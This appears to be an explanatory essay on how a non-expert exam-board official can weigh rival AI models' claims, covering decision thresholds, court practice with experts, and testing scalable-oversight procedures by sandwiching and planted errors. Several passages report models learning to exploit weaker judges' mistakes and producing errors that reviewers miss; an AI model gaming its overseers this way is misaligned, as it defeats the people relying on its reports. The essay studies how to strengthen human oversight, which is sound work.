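Goldman considers track records perhaps the novice's best evidence, because novices can later check some statements that only experts can assess at first. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge, especially if there were so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely.

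For the official, this works only if the old questions resemble the new one. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models as judges. Phi-4 was the best at marking answers right or wrong against an answer key, but came ninth at scoring the quality of conversations. Phi-4-Reasoning, a related model trained to reason, came first at scoring conversations. The reference scores for the conversations came from two larger models, not from people, and larger judges may be more consistent. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a model on questions about candidates' stress just because it is good at timetables.

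Another reason for caution is that developers training a model can reward correct answers where they can check them, but elsewhere they often have to reward answers that people or other models approve of. A model's record on checkable questions may therefore overstate its reliability on the rest. The official could best test a model on old disputes of the same kind that later results settled, such as what happened to marks when the board last shortened a season. She may find only three or four, and the model's training data may include the outcomes.

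### What courts do with rival experts

American courts screen experts before a jury hears them. From 1923, many courts asked whether an expert's method had general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the method's reliability themselves, considering factors such as its error rate and whether it could be tested. Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, argues that many judges ignore the science when they do this. Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, questions whether judges should have the task and proposes that courts follow the consensus of the relevant experts instead. Cheng's proposal helps only where a consensus exists and the court can identify it.

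A US federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. This removes the expert's incentive to please one side, but the judge may defer to the expert, and American judges have seldom used the power. Australian courts often have opposing experts give evidence together. The experts first meet and write down where they agree and disagree, then answer the judge's questions and question each other.

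There is little evidence that either practice makes verdicts more accurate. Judges who have questioned experts as a group tend to like doing so, and it can save time, but courts rarely learn the right answer afterwards, so it is hard to count the errors it prevents.

The exam board can use both methods. It could pay a statistician for two hours to read the two models' cases without knowing which model wrote which, much as OpenAI asked outside physicists to review its Yang–Mills proof. Another model would be cheaper, but it might make the same errors as the prover. The official could also have both models produce a joint list of the points where their cases agree, the points where they conflict, and the results that would change each model's answer. One point of agreement might be that any effect should show up in last year's marks.

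### How sure the official has to be

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The board's rules normally put it on the district, which wants an exception to the ten-day limit. But the official is ruling on the model's claim that the shorter season is harmless, and wrongly accepting that claim would be harder to undo than hiring a hall for two unnecessary days. She can reasonably require proof of the claim and make twelve days the default.

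How much evidence the claim then needs depends on the stakes. Let G be what the board gains by approving a true claim and L what it loses by approving a false one, both compared with the default. If p is the probability that the claim is true, approval is worthwhile on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose a ten-day season saves £20,000, but if the model is wrong, appeals, resits and lost marks do harm that the board values at £180,000. The threshold for approval is then a 180,000 / (180,000 + 20,000), or 90%, probability that the model is right. At 90%, the expected gain and the expected loss are both £18,000.

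The official is far short of that. Two comparable models disagree, so she has little reason to move much from 50%. Even if the rival had agreed, and both models were as reliable as those in the safety comparisons, she would have reached only about 75%.

The official can also use the threshold to decide which further evidence is worth buying. If her estimate is 50%, a check that settled the question would be worth up to £10,000, because it would have a 50% chance of saving the board £20,000. A statistician's opinion that could raise her estimate only to 80% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the official would keep the twelve days either way.

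The formula's result is only as reliable as the value of p, so the official should base p on facts she can name rather than on how convincing an argument feels.

### Changing the question

She may be able to make the dispute matter less. Suppose the ten-day timetable gives 2,400 candidates two exams on the same day. She can ask the model for a timetable that does this to at most 60 candidates, and count them in her spreadsheet. If the harm is proportional to the number of candidates affected, L falls from £180,000 to £4,500 and the threshold falls from 90% to about 18%. She could then approve the shorter season even if she has no idea which model is right about marks. Before approving it, she should check who the 60 are, because the harm would be greater if they all had medical conditions.

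If no such timetable exists, the official can ask for a prediction she can test soon. The board has last year's marks, and can compare each candidate's result in the second exam of a day with their other results. Before either model sees the data, the stronger one predicts a gap of less than one mark and the rival predicts a gap of two to four. Suppose a gap of less than one mark has a 60% chance of appearing if the stronger model is right and a 5% chance if the rival is. Finding such a gap would raise her confidence in the stronger model from 50% to about 92% (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05)), just over the threshold. The test would be useless if both models had predicted the same result, and much weaker if this year's candidates or papers were very different from last year's.

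The official can also limit approval to a step that the board can reverse. The board could book the halls for twelve days, keep the right until May to cancel the last two, and try the shorter timetable in February's mock exams. This limits the loss if the model is wrong, provided somebody measures the results and can act on them before May. Running the real exams over ten days "as a trial" would not be reversible, because the board could not give candidates another fair first attempt.

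### When "cannot rule" is the right verdict

Sometimes none of this is possible. Last year's records may be missing, the mock exams over, and the statistician as unsure as everyone else. If the official's reasonable estimates run from 60% to 95%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and her verdict would depend on which one she happened to pick. This is close to the coin toss Brewer objects to, so she should record that she cannot rule.

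When the board cannot rule, the default takes effect, as it would after a rejection. Similarly, when the evidence in court is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. But recording a plain rejection might lead a colleague to think the claim had failed a test or the case was closed. A record of "cannot rule" should state what remains in dispute, what evidence would settle it and when the board will look again.

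It isn't a neutral verdict, because somebody bears the consequences of the default. Here the board spends £20,000, perhaps unnecessarily. In other cases the default is the dangerous option. Suppose a model warns that the roof of an exam hall may collapse, and no engineer can inspect it before Monday's exam. Moving the exam costs £3,000, while a collapse would do harm worth millions, so the official should move it even if she thinks the warning has only a 1% chance of being right. She should also count such warnings, because a model that issued one every week could end up determining where every exam takes place.

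## Testing a review procedure before relying on it

Suppose the exam board wants a standing procedure for next season in which the stronger model answers, a critic responds, and an official rules the same afternoon. Before adopting it, the board should find out how many false claims would get through. It cannot rely on anyone else's record, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. To run its own test, the board needs cases where someone knows the right answer, but it wants to use the procedure on cases its officials could not have solved.

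### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group then works with the model and tries to do as well as the experts would. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, or people who speak only English might supervise a translation into French with just a dictionary.

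The board could run such a test as follows:

1. A statistician collects old disputes about exam results that she can settle with confidence and the officials cannot.
2. The stronger model answers each one.
3. The officials rule on the answers using the new procedure, without help from the statistician or anything she has written.
4. The statistician grades their rulings.

If the officials change the procedure after seeing their grades, they need new disputes for the next round. They want a procedure that works on the first attempt, because real cases arrive without grades. Researchers still use this design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close non-experts come to the results of expert supervision.

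Sandwiching can only test a review procedure on questions that experts can answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that experts disagree on some research questions, so there may be no agreed answer key. Partial knowledge is sometimes enough. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's performance from "complementary" labels, which identify a wrong answer without saying which one is right. Suppose each question has four options, and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random, without knowing which option is right. A wrong answer from the model will match the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if 5% of the model's answers match, about 15% are wrong.

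### What the first study found

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from practice exams in specialised subjects. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The researchers used the answers supplied with each set in place of experts.

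| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored higher than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided. This seems encouraging for human oversight, but the results come from only four people per set. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each set for doing much better alone than the others. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which officials deciding real cases never see.

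Participants were also too confident. When the researchers combined the four people's answers, the combined confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from this study. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. If cross-examining the model had exposed its errors, one might have expected accuracy to rise with the number of messages.

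Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose an official knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the others from four options. Alone, she scores about 55. A model that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question scores 60. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she scores 76 (40 + 0.6 × 60). These figures resemble the MMLU results, even though she caught none of the model's errors on the 60 questions she couldn't answer.

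This strategy provides no oversight where the board needs it. As the questions get harder, the official knows fewer answers, and once she knows none, her score equals the model's. If the model improves to 95%, her score on the original questions rises to 97%, but she still accepts every error on the 60 questions she cannot answer.

The message counts do not prove that people used this strategy, since hard questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy also cannot explain the gain on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern there, and few people could have known the answer without help. Participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's answers, at least when they have the original text.

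### The baseline to beat

On questions a judge can't answer herself, she can match the model's accuracy by always accepting its answer. If a review procedure helps her do better than she would alone, but no better than she would by always accepting, the improvement may only reflect the model's greater accuracy.

This baseline is hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. After 20 minutes of web research per question, their own participants did no better than the model. They recommend comparing any new procedure with one in which the model argues for the answer it chose. They knew of no public test in which human judges of a frontier model had outperformed that procedure.

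The board should therefore score three arrangements on the same disputes: always accepting the model's answer, having an official read only the model's case, and using the full procedure with the critic. The first needs no officials, since its score is the model's own. If the full procedure does no better than the second arrangement, the critic adds to the officials' work without improving their rulings.

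### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An official who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Another official catches 60 of the 100 errors but also rejects 90 of the 900 correct answers. She rules correctly in only 870 cases, or 87%. But of the 850 answers she accepts, only 40 (4.7%) are wrong, compared with 10% of those the first official accepts.

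| | Always accepts | Catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Errors caught | 0% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 0% | 10% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 10% | 4.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The second official scores much higher on macro-F1, the measure that Elasky and colleagues used in their critic trial. Kenton and colleagues used a correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth in their 2026 training experiment, which would be 0.42 for the second official.

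The board should still report both the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers rejected, because a single score hides the balance between them. If the two shares are equal, the official might as well reject answers at random. Here they are 60% and 10%, so she can tell good answers from bad ones. She prevents 60 false acceptances and causes 90 false rejections, so her work is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false rejection.

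### Planting errors

A reliable model produces few errors to test with. If it is wrong in one case in ten, the board needs about 600 graded cases to see 60 errors. The board can save time by planting errors. Someone changes a sound answer so that its claim is false, then gives it to an official who does not know which cases have been altered.

Even if an official catches all 60 planted errors in such a test, a miss rate of about 5% remains plausible. An official who misses one error in 20 would still catch all 60 about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

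| Planted errors, with none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

One miss in 60 raises the limit from 5% to nearly 8%. If the official catches 36 of the 60, her true rate could be between about 47% and 72%. These figures also assume that the errors are independent. If ten officials each see the same six errors, the 60 results are not independent, because one unusually easy error would add ten successes.

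The board also needs unaltered cases, or it will not notice an official who objects to everything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four versions of each scientific paper. One is unaltered, and each of the other three contains four errors: a general one and one each in the mathematics, numbers and citations. Across these three, each kind of error appears once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. Spreading the errors out keeps each version closer to an ordinary paper.

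At one case an afternoon, 60 altered and 60 unaltered cases would take 120 afternoons, or ten each for 12 officials. But half of these cases contain errors, compared with perhaps one in ten in ordinary work, and officials who notice this may become more suspicious than usual. The board could check for this by planting a few errors among real cases during the season, provided somebody removes them before they affect a decision.

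### Which errors to plant

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors. Litvak then made the test harder, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. The best system caught 71 of the new errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

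All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about whether the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured, and no system pointed out that either was missing. Human judges in Ought's experiment had similar trouble noticing missing evidence, so the board should delete some necessary steps from its test arguments as well as corrupting others.

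Litvak did not measure false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were justified. Some probably were, because the original papers had faults of their own. An unaltered case may also have real faults, so if an official rejects one, the statistician should read the objection before counting it as a false rejection.

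### Errors that nobody planted

A review that catches every planted error may still miss the errors a model makes by itself. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a score that combines automatic checks on a model's answers to database questions. Its designers had built the checks to catch failures they expected, such as a query that names a nonexistent table. On 1,534 test questions, the score only weakly predicted which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, it rated the right one higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the score to filter answers also meant withholding 35.7% of the correct ones. Nearly all of its useful signal came from checking whether the model's results agreed when it was asked the same question five times.

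Their example of a mistake that is hard to notice comes from a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the sites whose location column names the state, and returns 2. The right answer is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The column exists and the query counts its entries correctly, so rerunning it would not reveal the mistake. Someone planting an error would more likely change the 2 to a 5, which a reviewer could catch by running the query again.

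People can plant only errors they can think of, and an official from the same office probably knows to look for those. A planted error also tends to conflict with the text around it, because that text was written to support the right answer. When a model makes a mistake early in an argument, the rest of the argument may be fully consistent with it. Training a model on reviewers' verdicts can also make it more likely to produce errors that reviewers miss. A stronger model may therefore make errors that neither the person planting errors nor the official would have recognised.

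The board can reduce the difference by collecting real model errors that people discovered later. It can also ask a strong model to plant errors and keep the ones a first reviewer misses. It should report results for the two kinds separately. The real errors are still a biased sample, since the hardest ones to see may remain undiscovered.

### As the capability gap grows

A test with today's model may not predict how the same official will do with a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games in which one model oversees another in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten times as often as they lose. In all four games, the estimated chance of successful oversight generally fell as the overseen model's lead in general ability grew.

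In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers and a third judged them. More capable judges did better on three of the four question sets. More capable debaters gained no clear advantage, which is expected because they argued against each other. Engels and colleagues then estimated that debate across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even if a chain of intermediate models could share the oversight.

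That estimate for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Each question set contributed only 20 questions, and all the judges were models. The general decline is a good reason to expect problems, but the 51.7% figure does not measure how well a human official would do.

Later training experiments support the concern but don't establish what causes the decline. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with a weaker judge, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes sooner.

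*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* tried to separate the effect of a judge's skill from the effect of its advantage over the model in training. In one comparison, a judge with a larger advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more skilled judge with a smaller advantage. Skill may therefore matter more than the advantage, but 12 pairings of small models were too few to separate the two effects. The board should measure its officials' catch rate with each new model instead of predicting it from the model's rating.

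### When to test again

The board should repeat the test whenever a change could affect which errors the model makes or which ones the officials catch:

- **The model changes.** This can happen without notice. Litvak points out that providers sometimes update a model while keeping its name.
- **The critic changes.** A critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a new version may not be.
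- **The cases change.** Success with timetables says little about disputes over marks.
- **The officials or their tools change.** A new checklist or less time per case can alter both error rates.
- **The model trains on the officials' verdicts.** Its errors may then shift towards those they accept.

Each test needs new errors. Officials remember the old ones, and once somebody publishes a test, developers may train models on it.

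A review procedure can also stop being worth using when the model improves. Suppose the model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, while the official still catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers. In 1,000 cases she now catches six errors and rejects 99 correct answers, which is 16.5 false rejections for each error caught, up from 1.5. The ratio is even higher if the remaining errors are harder to see.

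Between full tests, a small monthly check can detect a large decline. Suppose the officials normally catch 80% of planted errors, and the board runs a full test whenever they catch 13 or fewer out of 20 in a monthly check. If their catch rate is still 80%, about 9% of checks will trigger an unnecessary full test. If it has fallen to 60%, a single check will trigger a full test about 75% of the time, and at least one of two checks will trigger one about 94% of the time.
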